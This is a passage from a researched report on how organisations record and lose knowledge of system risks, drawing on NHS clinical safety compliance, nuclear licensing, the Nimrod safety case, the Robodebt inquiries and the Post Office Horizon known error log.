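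Compliance with clinical safety standards is poor. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (regional planning bodies) in England. Of these, 204 replied and 178 gave usable figures, covering 14,747 deployments. Among the deployments with safety data, 17.3% had both safety cases, 13.3% had one, and 70.1% had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the tools had both. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and sixteen reported that none of their tools had a recorded assessment.

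The figures are approximate. The three shares add up to slightly more than 100%, and respondents clearly disagreed about what to count, since three hospital trusts reported using only three digital tools each. Oskrochi and colleagues also measured whether an organisation could report a safety case, not whether anyone had ever written one, so some of the missing documents may be in a former employee's folders. For somebody asking about a tool years later, a document nobody can find is little more use than one that was never written.

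A follow-up by the same researchers looked for the causes. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The first study found an average of 107 deployments per trust, so there was roughly one officer for every 80 tools. This ratio probably overstates the time available, because most officers did the work alongside another job, and eleven organisations had given it to a senior leader such as the chief nurse. Thirty-seven organisations claimed legal exemptions from answering the original request, usually because of the cost and time involved. Many of them said they had no central register or could not access the data.

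The researchers also found that staff understood the standards poorly and that nobody routinely monitored or enforced compliance. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health providers, to do both. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* announced that both standards were under review, partly to keep them practical. Clearer standards would be easier to understand, but a hospital would still need someone with the time to write the safety case.

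### Treating a reorganisation as a safety risk

The rules so far cover changes to a system or to the person who signs for it. British nuclear regulation also covers changes to the organisation around them. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by 39 Essex Chambers, explains that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. The last, reproduced in ONR's *LC 36*, requires the licensee to control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". Before making such a change, licensees must grade it by its importance to safety and justify it in writing.

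A licensee planning a reorganisation needs something to compare the change with. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes the baseline as the licensee's demonstration that its structure, staffing and skills are enough to manage nuclear safety. Suppose a site wants to merge two engineering teams and save four posts. Its managers check the baseline to see what those posts contribute and find, say, that one of the four engineers is the only person who understands an old cooling circuit. They then have to keep the post, train somebody else first, or explain why the site can do without that knowledge, and in each case the file will show that they knew only one person had it.

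The licensee can't leave this knowledge with its contractors either. In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, ONR expects the licensee to show that its own staff understand the plant's design and safety case well enough. A council that relies on its supplier to explain an AI tool would not meet that expectation.

Condition 36 would have caught the lapse of the housing department's manual check. The officers who read every request would have been listed as a safeguard in a baseline, and losing them would have required a written justification. No rule in the previous section would clearly have done this.

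However, ONR's guides describe what inspectors should look for, which is not evidence that the condition prevents bad reorganisations. The method is also expensive. Nuclear operators have specialist safety staff and a regulator that knows their sites, while a city council may reorganise every time its budget shrinks. A council could afford a much smaller version, in which anyone proposing to merge a team or cut its posts must first check which AI systems depend on the people in that team.

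### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft of 1960s design, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked a senior barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, appeared in 2009. The case is a severe test of the idea that a signed safety document preserves knowledge, although it concerns fuel and hot pipes rather than machine learning.

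The Nimrod had such a document, a safety case that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up in the years before the accident. The Ministry of Defence's project team had signed it off, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems had left a large share of the hazards open or unclassified. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

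Haddon-Cave connected this to the years of cuts and mergers at the ministry from 1998, which took attention and experienced people away from airworthiness. Nobody had to assess how those changes would affect safety, although a nuclear licensee would have had to.

The paper trail did settle one of the three questions, because Haddon-Cave could establish who had prepared, checked and approved the safety case. He criticised individuals at all three organisations by name. As a record of known limitations, the safety case was worse than an empty file, because it gave later readers a reason to stop looking. Someone who took over the project in 2005 would have found a finished safety case with the right approvals, and would have had to check the individual hazards to see how little there was to support those approvals.

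One accident can't show how often this happens, because inquiries are held after crashes and not when a safety case leads a team to move a fuel pipe in time to prevent one. But the pressures Haddon-Cave described, such as an old system with a good record and a customer short of experts, are fairly common outside aviation.

### What a second signature adds

The Nimrod case gives some support to the sceptical view that signatures preserve blame and little else. A signature proves that a person took responsibility, but not that they understood the risk. The prospect of blame may even make the file worse, if staff describe faults vaguely to protect the signatory or the signatory prefers not to ask about them.

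Blame is still useful, and not only in court. People tend to read a document more carefully when they have to sign it. If the document turns out to be bad, an investigator at least knows whom to interview.

NIST's rule is a better answer because it requires each new official to read the file afresh. The new official did not choose the system and has no past decision to defend. They can ask what an unexplained column means while the person who knows still works there. If the explanation goes into the new decision document, the file improves with each handover.

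The Nimrod safety case is evidence against this reply too, because it was a fresh look at an old aircraft. The reviewers had the hazards to examine but assumed the aircraft was safe. A new official with a month to sign for eighty systems would probably do the same. The argument for re-signing is reasonable, but it rests on how people ought to behave rather than on any measurement of what successors learn.

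How well a successor understands the risk they are signing for depends largely on what they are given to read. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the organisation that relies on them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. A new head of housing could read an honest five-page account of the repairs tool in an afternoon and then question the district manager about it. They would be more likely to sign a three-hundred-page document from the supplier without reading it properly.

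The successor also needs an option besides signing or stopping the system. Few people in their first month will switch off a tool that a whole department relies on, so if that is the only alternative, they will sign. NIST's option of setting new conditions gives them another choice. The new head of housing could keep the tool running, require officers to go back to reading every complaint about damp and mould, and leave the original end date in place.

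## Robodebt: what three inquiries could and could not reconstruct

The Nimrod investigator had a signed safety case to start from, but nobody wrote an equivalent document for Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme. Investigators had to piece the decision together from emails, drafts and memories. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and involved no machine learning. AAP reported in *Grossly disappointing* that the government recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019 and falsely accused many welfare recipients of owing money. It also reported links between the program and several suicides.

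Three inquiries followed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, published its *Report* in 2023. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* describes how a taskforce then examined whether individual officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission: five officials and the former minister for social services, Scott Morrison.

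### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases each fortnight's income support on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office could give the government only annual totals. Robodebt's software spread a person's annual wages evenly over the fortnights the total covered, compared the result with what the person had reported, and sent them a request to explain any discrepancy. If they could not disprove it, the department demanded the money back.

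Suppose a casual worker remains employed by one shop all year. For 13 fortnights she gets no shifts and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. For the other 13 she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her annual wages are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

| In each fortnight on benefits | What happened | After averaging |
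|---|---|---|
| Wages | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. To prove it, she might have to find old payslips, because the scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11.

Welfare agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years, but only after experienced officers had tried to get the real figures from employers and recipients. Robodebt used it whenever the recipient failed to supply better information. Officials later defended the scheme as long-standing practice, a claim that was hard for an outsider to reject because it was partly true.

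In November 2014, before the launch, staff applied averaging to cases from 2010–11, and 94% came out as overpayments. A memo the next month recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. The memo documented a known limitation, but it was titled "PAYG High Level Assumptions" (PAYG is the Australian system for taxing wages), so someone searching later for a list of faults could easily miss it.

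### From the first objections to cabinet

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. The emails that the National Anti-Corruption Commission collected show why Human Services wanted the scheme. A manager explained on 12 November 2014 that the department had received tax matches for 260,000 people for one year but had the staff to check only about 30,000. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for business integrity, expected savings of nearly $1 billion over four years.

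Social Services had identified the legal problem by then. On 7 November David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that averaging over a long period "does not accord with legislation". The department's lawyers replied more cautiously on 18 December, writing in a single sentence that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed either opinion to Human Services before Christmas.

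In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, acting head of the social security policy group, advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, that the law would not support such debts. Social Services sent its objections to Human Services on 20 January. What happened two days later is unusually well documented:

- At 1 pm Whitecross told Withnell in a conference call that averaging could not by itself establish an overpayment. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this, but replied that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the missing information.
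- At 3:38 pm a Human Services officer sought approval to ask the department's own lawyers about averaging. Her director, Jason Ryman, replied 12 minutes later: "Just hold on this at the moment."
- At 4:27 pm Withnell sent his own deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, a new description of the plan. He had removed the references to averaging and to any need for new legislation.

The successive drafts show how the description changed from there.

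| Version of the proposal | Averaging | New legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2015 | Described as "income smoothing" | May be needed |
| 22 January, 4:27 pm | Removed | Removed |
| 28 January | Not mentioned by name | Needed, on Social Services' advice |
| Minute to Morrison, signed 20 February | Not mentioned by name | Needed, on Social Services' advice |
| Cabinet proposal, afternoon of 27 February | Passage removed | Not required |
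| Cabinet committee, 25 March | Not mentioned | Not required |

By signing the minute, Morrison agreed that the two departments should keep working on policy and legislative changes. A week later, on the morning of 27 February, Withnell and his colleague Scott Britton met Murray Kimber and Paul McBride of Social Services. By early afternoon Ryman had followed Withnell's instructions and cut a passage about spreading income equally over the period of employment. In its place was a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

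Some staff at Social Services still had doubts. On 4 March their lawyer advised that at least some parts of the wider package needed legislation. Kimber asked Human Services to add a note about this, but it never did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered whether Ryman and Britton sincerely thought legislation unnecessary or had misread some separate constitutional advice. It concluded that "it is difficult to say" after ten years and with imperfect memories.

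On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that examines budget proposals, approved the measure, one of 51 from the social services portfolio. The papers show why the government adopted Robodebt and which limitations officials knew about. They contain no record of ministers accepting the risk, because officials had removed mention of it from the proposal.

Whitecross, who had put the objections most directly, held the acting post only in January and February. After the conference call he did not expect to see the plan again. McBride, whose post he had been filling, went to the meeting on 27 February. Even so, the evidence that staff turnover caused a loss of knowledge is thin. Whitecross had a permanent job in the same group, and Wilson sent him the draft proposal for comment on 4 March. Kimber had helped write the objections in January and was also at the February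 meeting. Social Services still had people who knew the problem, but their understanding of the plan had changed.

### The Ombudsman's investigation in 2017

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services still had its 2014 legal advice, but the Royal Commission found that Wilson and her colleague Catherine Halbert did not mention it when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017.

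In February, the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice. Social Services sent a document that combined the 2014 advice with a new opinion its lawyers had written after the inquiry began. The department said the 2014 advice concerned a different plan, which Human Services had since revised. It did not send the 2014 instructions, in which staff had described the plan to the lawyers. The Royal Commission found that these instructions plainly showed this claim was false. A one-sentence opinion is hard to interpret without the instructions that show what question it answers.

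The new opinion was poor as well as convenient. Neilson (2023) writes in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that it treated averaging as a "last resort" and cited no legislation or case law. The lawyer who wrote it told the Royal Commission that she had felt pressure to "meet the departmental business need". In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and Human Services resumed it after having paused it in January.

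Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to look at the scheme's operating problems. The department paid the rest of PwC's fee without receiving the final report, which was largely complete. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), had told a PwC employee not to provide the report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC and the department for any record of such an instruction, but neither produced one. The lack of a record proves little, because a spoken instruction would not have left one.

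### A draft opinion and a paid invoice

In May 2018 Human Services sent Social Services a tribunal decision that the law did not allow averaging for youth allowance. Social Services then asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether the method was lawful. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022), which covered the evidence of Social Services lawyer Anne Pulford, described the firm's draft advice as potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme. Clayton Utz offered to rework the draft, although it had little room to do so. The department paid the bill, but nobody took steps to finalise the advice.

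Neilson reported that the Royal Commission found no record of how the department decided to pay without getting a final version. Campbell, who became secretary of Social Services in December 2017, said she did not learn of the advice until November 2019. The invoice is good evidence that the department commissioned the work, but it does not show who left the opinion as a draft or whether that was deliberate. A successor who found the draft would not know whether the firm had changed its mind, the department had rejected the advice, or somebody had stopped replying.

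Social Services did not urgently pass the Clayton Utz draft to Human Services. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told Human Services that it had no proper basis for raising debts solely by averaging. Human Services took six weeks to tell Social Services. The Royal Commission considered that if Social Services had shared the draft in August 2018, it should have led Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General earlier.

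### What the inquiries had to work with

| | Royal Commission | Public Service Commission taskforce | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The scheme's origin, design and operation | Whether officials broke the code of conduct | Whether six people engaged in serious corrupt conduct |
| Period | August 2022 to July 2023 | From July 2023 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
| Evidence | More than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses | The Royal Commission's evidence and the replies of 16 current and former officials | The Royal Commission's exhibits, new document requests and 39 people examined in private |

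The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce documents, and its search seems to have been thorough. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission made its own requests in 2025, the two departments handed over about 150 documents, and nearly all the relevant ones were copies of papers it already had. Different kinds of record answered different questions:

| Surviving record | What it established | What it left open |
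|---|---|---|
| Emails | Who knew of the legal objection, and when | What people said in calls and meetings |
| Successive drafts | When the references to averaging and legislation disappeared | Why each person accepted the new wording |
| Signed brief to the minister | That a warning about legislation reached him | What he understood from it |
| Another minister's notebook | That avoiding legislation came up on 2 February 2015 | Who raised it |
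| Calendar entries | That people had planned a meeting | Whether it took place, and what they discussed |
| Invoice for the 2018 advice | That the department paid for a draft | Who decided not to finalise it |

Emails can also make people seem more confident than they were. On 21 January 2015 Ryman asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One of them, Tenille Collins, replied that she did not think so. Yet in a passage cited in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, the Royal Commission recorded that Collins had reservations, and that Ryman shared them but felt pressed for time.

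The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to rely on testimony for the most important conversations. Wilson testified that in late February 2015 Golightly told her Morrison wanted the scheme to go ahead without new legislation. The commission did not examine Golightly as a witness. Her email to Wilson on 26 February confirms that they had spoken by telephone, but it says the things Morrison had agreed to included further work on legislation. Wilson also described a conversation with Kimber in early March that persuaded her the legal problem had gone away, but Kimber could not remember the conversation.

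The evidence about the meeting on 27 February is better but still mixed. Withnell admitted telling the Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging to calculate debts, and McBride confirmed this. Britton, who was also there, did not hear it and said it would have surprised him. The only written source the commission cites for Withnell's description is an email from 15 January 2017. Its author wrote it nearly two years after the meeting, the day before Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff, so it is closer to testimony than to a record.

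This reliance on testimony made prosecution harder. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither of them for prosecution, because the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal court and key admissions made during the investigation could not be used there. Dated minutes of the February meeting might have made a difference in Withnell's case.

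### Where the two commissions disagreed

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Morrison, Campbell, Halbert and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The Royal Commission had made serious findings against all four. The two bodies applied different tests, so their results do not always conflict, but they disagreed about some of the facts.

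The inquiries differed on why Social Services stopped objecting in 2015. The Royal Commission rejected the department's later claim that Human Services had met its concerns by revising the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that averaging had remained part of the plan, but found that Withnell had led Social Services to believe otherwise. On this account, Social Services stopped objecting because one of its partners had deceived it. The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was ‘double-crossed’ on legality of robodebt* (2023) reported that McBride had made the same complaint in evidence to the Royal Commission.

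The later finding is probably right about the deception, since it fits both Withnell's admission and the change he ordered to the draft that day. On 2 March, officials at Social Services told their lawyers that some assumptions behind the earlier advice had changed, which is what they would have written if they believed him. But one of them noted the same day that the "no legislation" entry did not match his understanding. The assurance explains why senior people relaxed, but it does not fully explain why nobody insisted on seeing how Human Services would calculate a debt without averaging or more staff.

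The other disagreement is about what Morrison should have noticed. The Royal Commission read the minute he signed as describing averaging and the need for new legislation to permit it, and found that he had understood this. Five weeks later he took the cabinet committee a proposal that mentioned neither. The Commission therefore asked whether he knew the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided an obvious question.

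The National Anti-Corruption Commission described a process that made it easier for a minister to miss the change. The minute no longer mentioned averaging by name. Page 2 indicated that the work could proceed under existing arrangements, though new legislation would strengthen it. The clearer warning was on page 10. Committee members worked mainly from short summaries, in meetings of four to six hours over several weeks. The commission accepted that they "must trust in the integrity of the Cabinet process".

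Morrison's signature shows that he approved the minute, but no archive could show what he understood from page 10. The departments could have made that much easier to determine by including a sentence in the March proposal explaining why legislation was no longer necessary. He would then have either accepted a stated reason or had an obvious false statement to challenge.

### Missing notes and a closed database

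The Australian Public Service Commission's *Insight 8* reports that officials did not consistently record important conversations and decisions, and did not always keep the records they made. This limited the taskforce's ability to substantiate some assertions about what officials had done. Poor records can protect a guilty official, but they can do as much harm to an innocent one who cannot show what they said at the time.

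Some people under investigation struggled to get the documents they needed to defend themselves, especially if they had left the public service. Agencies generally kept electronic records but not necessarily diaries and notebooks. The notebook in the table above belonged to Marise Payne, then minister for human services, and her notes are the only surviving written record of her call with Golightly on 2 February 2015. An official whose department had discarded a similar notebook would have had to rely on memory alone. The taskforce acknowledged that some retention periods may have expired, and suggested putting senior officials' working papers in a repository, particularly when the officials leave an agency.

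The Royal Commission's own records also became harder to use after it finished. Its document database went out of service, leaving only the material on its public website available, and some of the people the taskforce was investigating then had difficulty getting documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was better placed because the Royal Commission had sent it many thousands of documents with the referrals, but it still had to ask the Attorney-General's Department for some statements by Morrison and Campbell. The departments presumably still hold most of the originals, but much of the work an inquiry does to bring scattered papers together is lost if nobody is responsible for the collection afterwards.

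### Forgetting and concealment

Some of the failures were ordinary losses of information. On 3 March 2015 a Social Services official sent a warning about legislation to the budget team at Human Services, who were to forward it to Ryman. It reached him three days later. A second message, sent the next day, apparently never reached him. Wilson had not seen her own department's legal advice of 4 March when she discussed the question with Kimber. A file shared by the two departments and containing all the legal advice would have helped in each case.

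Better filing would have done much less about the deception. In 2017 the 2014 advice was on file, easy to find and understandable, so none of the four failures set out earlier applied. Social Services had both the advice and the instructions, but sent the Ombudsman only the advice, with a misleading explanation. Withnell likewise knew that averaging was part of the plan when he told Social Services that it was not. Better filing makes such conduct easier to expose afterwards and may deter some people, but it can't make an official send the right documents.

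Several episodes fall somewhere between forgetting and concealment. In January 2015, Ryman postponed asking for legal advice about averaging because he thought the department was "very safe" on the policy advice it already had. The officials who left the Clayton Utz opinion in draft may have been hiding it, or may have put off an unpleasant task until someone else had to deal with it. An investigator can't easily tell which, because people who would rather not know something create few records about it.

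Investigators examined Robodebt because it had done great harm and a court had found it unlawful, so the case can't show how common these problems are. Few failed systems will ever get an inquiry that collects 958,000 documents. A similar scheme that officials dropped after recording the same objection would probably have left no public trace. The case shows that a department can keep enough emails to identify the minute a sentence was deleted and still be unable to establish who decided to ignore a legal opinion. Anyone could check Robodebt's calculation by hand, but with a machine-learning system, investigators would also have needed the old model and its test data.

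The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended several changes that would make records available to people outside the team that made them. It said that legal advice on whether a proposal needs legislation should go with the proposal to other agencies and cabinet ministers. It also said that the two departments should share legal advice where their work overlaps, and that the Ombudsman should keep a log of communications with any agency under investigation. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that those on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman are now in place.

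Officials could still lie under these rules, but they would have to mislead more people, some of whom would have the relevant documents. The Royal Commission also wanted departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Under that rule, someone at Social Services would have had to record by about November 2018, a year before the scheme ended, why the Clayton Utz draft was still unfinished.

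## Post Office Horizon: known faults recorded by the supplier

The supplier of Horizon, the British Post Office's branch accounting system, kept the fullest record of the system's faults, whereas the Australian departments held the most damaging Robodebt documents in their own files. The Post Office told a court in 2017 that it did not use the supplier's record.

Horizon is conventional software with no machine learning. Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, described its calculations as essentially arithmetical, although it handled about six million transactions a day. Horizon began as a project to pay welfare benefits by card. When that project collapsed in 1999, the Post Office and the supplier, ICL Pathway, turned Horizon into a system for branches. Fujitsu already owned part of ICL and later absorbed it.

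Horizon has had three versions. Legacy Horizon reached branches from about September 1999 and ran until 2010. Horizon Online, also called HNG-X, replaced it and ran until 2017, when HNG-A took over.

Postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to check every four or five weeks that their cash and stock matched Horizon's figures. If the cash was short, the Post Office held them liable. Adrees Latif, a postmaster whom the Post Office had used to train others, testified that £2,000 disappeared from the system when he moved it between two terminals. Between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office also prosecuted people in England and Wales based on Horizon data. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. About 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress by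 mid-2025.

### Fault tickets and the known error log

When a branch reported a problem, Fujitsu's support staff opened a ticket, called a PEAK, where they recorded in date order their work to find and fix the fault. If the problem had come up before, they cited an entry in the known error log, or KEL. An entry described the fault's symptoms, and often its effect and cause, so the next engineer who met the same symptoms could look it up. According to Fujitsu's operations manual of January 2001, all four levels of support staff could search the log on an intranet, and a central support unit had to approve each entry.

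Fraser, the High Court judge in *Bates v Post Office*, examined these documents at length in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019). About 555 postmasters had brought the case over Horizon's reliability. The IT experts for the postmasters (Coyne) and the Post Office (Worden) agreed that the log and tickets were useful but incomplete. Engineers typically stopped updating a ticket when the software work was done, so it was unlikely to show whether anyone had compensated the branch.

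The code that engineers chose when closing a ticket was its least reliable part. Fraser found too many cases in which engineers had ruled out user error in the text and then closed the ticket under a misleading code. A Fujitsu witness offered totals of these codes as evidence, and Fraser rejected them. A Post Office manager who received only a monthly count of tickets by code would therefore have been misled.

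The text of the entries was much better evidence, because engineers wrote it for each other at the time. In February 2006 Fujitsu's Anne Chambers wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". In some documents Fujitsu staff debated whether to tell the Post Office or the postmasters about a fault.

Because the entries and tickets were dated, the court could work out how long a fault had lasted. In *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, Fraser (2019) listed 29 items with their years. He dated the effects of the Callendar Square bug from 2000 to 2010, although the parties had agreed only on 2000 to 2006. Not every item could distort a branch's accounts, but the Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies. Fraser expressly left open who at the Post Office had known what, and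 when. The log could prove only what Fujitsu knew, so evidence of the Post Office's knowledge would have to come from other sources.

### Getting the log into court

The claimants' solicitors asked for the "known error log" by name in April 2016. The full log took more than three years to emerge.

| Date | What the Post Office said or disclosed |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | The log was not relevant, if it existed |
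| October 2016 | It existed, but did not relate to the claim |
| July 2017 | Fujitsu controlled it, and it covered minor issues |
| May 2018 | Most of the log entries used at the trial |
| September 2018 | More than 218,000 tickets |
| October 2019, after the trial | About 5,000 further log entries, in versions that Fujitsu had said no longer existed |

At a hearing in October 2017 the Post Office's barrister called the log "a complete red herring" and gave the example of a printer that somebody had to kick. He was repeating what Fujitsu had told the Post Office, which was badly wrong. The Post Office could have checked, because it had a contractual right to see the log. Coyne learned of the tickets only when he read the log at Fujitsu's premises and saw that the entries cited them.

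The 5,000 late entries matter to anyone who has to establish when a fault was known. Fujitsu had said that staff constantly updated the log and that the old versions were gone. The experts estimated that Horizon changed about 20 to 25 times a week, so an entry as it stood in 2018 might not show what engineers had understood in 2006. Fujitsu had kept the old versions, but Fraser decided the case without them.

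### The separation from Royal Mail

Royal Mail Group owned the Post Office until 2012 and conducted the prosecutions. Hugh Flemington, who became head of the Post Office's legal team in August 2011, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in 2024 that his team handled only non-contentious matters, while another Royal Mail team ran the civil and criminal cases. The companies separated on 1 April 2012, and the Post Office became the prosecutor.

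In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office accepted that it had failed to brief incoming directors and senior executives properly at the separation. It said it was "particularly striking" that they apparently did not know the company prosecuted its own postmasters. It also accepted that staff had not shared key information about Horizon with other teams or with their superiors.

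Some documents also stayed with Royal Mail. During the 2019 trial the Post Office told the court that Royal Mail had refused to produce certain audit documents. Nobody had asked Royal Mail for them, and it readily handed them over when asked.

The effect on prosecutions became clear in June 2013, when Second Sight, a firm investigating Horizon for the Post Office, was about to report that the system had defects. Simon Clarke was a barrister at Cartwright King, the Post Office's outside prosecution solicitors. His *Advice on the Use of Expert Evidence* (2013) records that the Post Office telephoned Cartwright King to say that some Post Office staff had apparently known of bugs affecting up to 30 branches. Jarnail Singh, the Post Office's head of criminal litigation, had not known, and could not say who had or for how long. Second Sight published a figure of 76 branches, which it got from the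 Post Office.

Prosecutors had relied for years on a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, to explain Horizon to the courts. Clarke examined statements given between October 2012 and April 2013 in which Jenkins attested to the system's accuracy without mentioning two bugs he had told Second Sight about. Clarke advised that this breached an expert witness's duty and that prosecutors should stop using Jenkins, but did not examine why Jenkins had left the bugs out.

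Cartwright King then reviewed old prosecutions to see whether defendants should have been told about the bugs. The firm sifted 308 files, fully reviewed 53 cases and advised disclosure in 26, according to the Post Office's *Disclosure note in relation to the context for ‘The Clarke Advice’*, given to the Court of Appeal in late 2020. It looked only at cases since 1 January 2010, because the bugs then known were thought to affect only Horizon Online.

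That cut-off is the clearest example of harm from a fault list kept by another organisation. Fujitsu had been recording faults in Legacy Horizon since 2000, but people convicted before 2010 fell outside the review because their prosecutor knew of only two or three bugs. Nobody checked their cases against Fujitsu's log, though it might not have changed the outcome of every case.

### The weekly calls of 2013

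Clarke had advised the Post Office on 3 July 2013 to create a "single, central hub" for every Horizon defect, complaint and Fujitsu remedy, so that a future expert witness could find them. This would have given the Post Office its own list of faults, more than a decade after Horizon reached branches. Instead, the Post Office set up a weekly conference call and was to keep the minutes centrally.

On the evening of 31 July, after the third call, Martin Smith, a solicitor at Cartwright King, discussed disclosure by telephone. His *Note Entry for Case 37142* (2013) records that "JScott has instructed that typed minutes be scrapped", referring to John Scott of the Post Office's security team. Two days later, in *Disclosure: The Duty to Record and Retain Material* (2013), Clarke wrote that people had told him typed minutes of an earlier call had been destroyed, and that they had used the word "shredded".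 They had also told him that handwritten minutes were not to be typed up in future, and that the Post Office had been advised that if a matter was not minuted, it was not disclosable.

Clarke replied that this was wrong in criminal law. An investigator who learns something relevant must make a durable record of it and keep that record. The investigator knows of a fault even if nobody has written it down. Deciding not to keep minutes in order to avoid disclosure could amount to conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. The duty to record and keep information goes further than the EU AI Act's rule that deployers must report risks.

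The evidence about destruction is second-hand, since both lawyers were recording what others had told them. According to Newswav's *Post Office staff defended Horizon in ‘an almost religious panic’, inquiry told*, Clarke testified that he understood Scott to have been acting alone, not following Post Office policy. Crichton (2013), the Post Office's general counsel, also wrote in *Letter to Andy Cash from Susan Crichton re Horizon Calls* on 16 August that any such attempt would not have had the company's approval, and that another law firm would store the minutes. The minute-takers apparently still had their handwritten notes. Somebody probably tried to keep the calls off the record, and the lawyers' objections seem to have worked.

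Minutes of later calls survive and show a more ordinary weakness. The first set, *Regular Call re Horizon Issues* (2013), records that on 7 August a manager asked whether to continue, because the call might duplicate a meeting about branch losses. Nobody from Fujitsu is listed as attending that call or the one on 28 August, and nobody from the Post Office's IT team attended on 28 August either. However carefully the lawyers kept the minutes, they could record a fault only if one of the Post Office's other teams had already heard of it.

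### What staff knew or should have known

Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to postmasters and their compensation, but its introduction also includes findings about who knew of the faults. Some Fujitsu employees discovered before Legacy Horizon went into branches that it could show false losses. The inquiry was satisfied that "a number of senior, and not so senior" Post Office employees also knew this, or at the very least should have known it. It found without that qualification that employees of both companies knew of the problem in Horizon Online.

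These findings are hard to use in detail because Williams left the supporting evidence to later volumes. "Knew or should have known" covers both an executive who read about a bug and one who never asked, and only names and dates would show which was which. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reported that the inquiry expected to finish warning the people it planned to criticise no earlier than 31 August 2026. The later volumes do not appear to have come out by early December.

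### Whether the Post Office forgot or did not want to know

One account is that the Post Office lost its knowledge through poor handovers. Its closing statement, Flemington's evidence and Clarke's description of Singh's ignorance all support this, though the closing statement needs some caution because it suits a company in the Post Office's position to say that its executives were never told. Personal memory has not filled the gap. In *Amnesia hides names of individuals behind Post Offices head on a spike*, Computer Weekly reported that former lawyers questioned at the inquiry could not recall who had taken key decisions, and without a decision record nobody can name those people. The magazine called the lawyers' memory loss "convenient", though some of it may be genuine after so many years.

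Other documents suggest that people turned down chances to learn about the faults. In 2010 Rob Wilson, head of Royal Mail's criminal law team, warned in an email of the risks of an independent inquiry into Horizon. According to Computer Weekly's *‘Angry’ lawyer warned against Post Office computer investigation in 2010 email*, the Post Office instead produced an internal report that covered only the system's advantages. Computer Weekly also reported that the Post Office paid off a postmaster after an IT expert found problems that it did not want others to know about.

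In an email on 1 July 2016, Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about a Horizon error. A colleague requested an urgent review, then wrote to the same people later that day, "Can you stand down on this please?" The reason is blacked out in the copy that reached the court, and Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for standing down. That month the board heard that the company's IT was "not fit for purpose".

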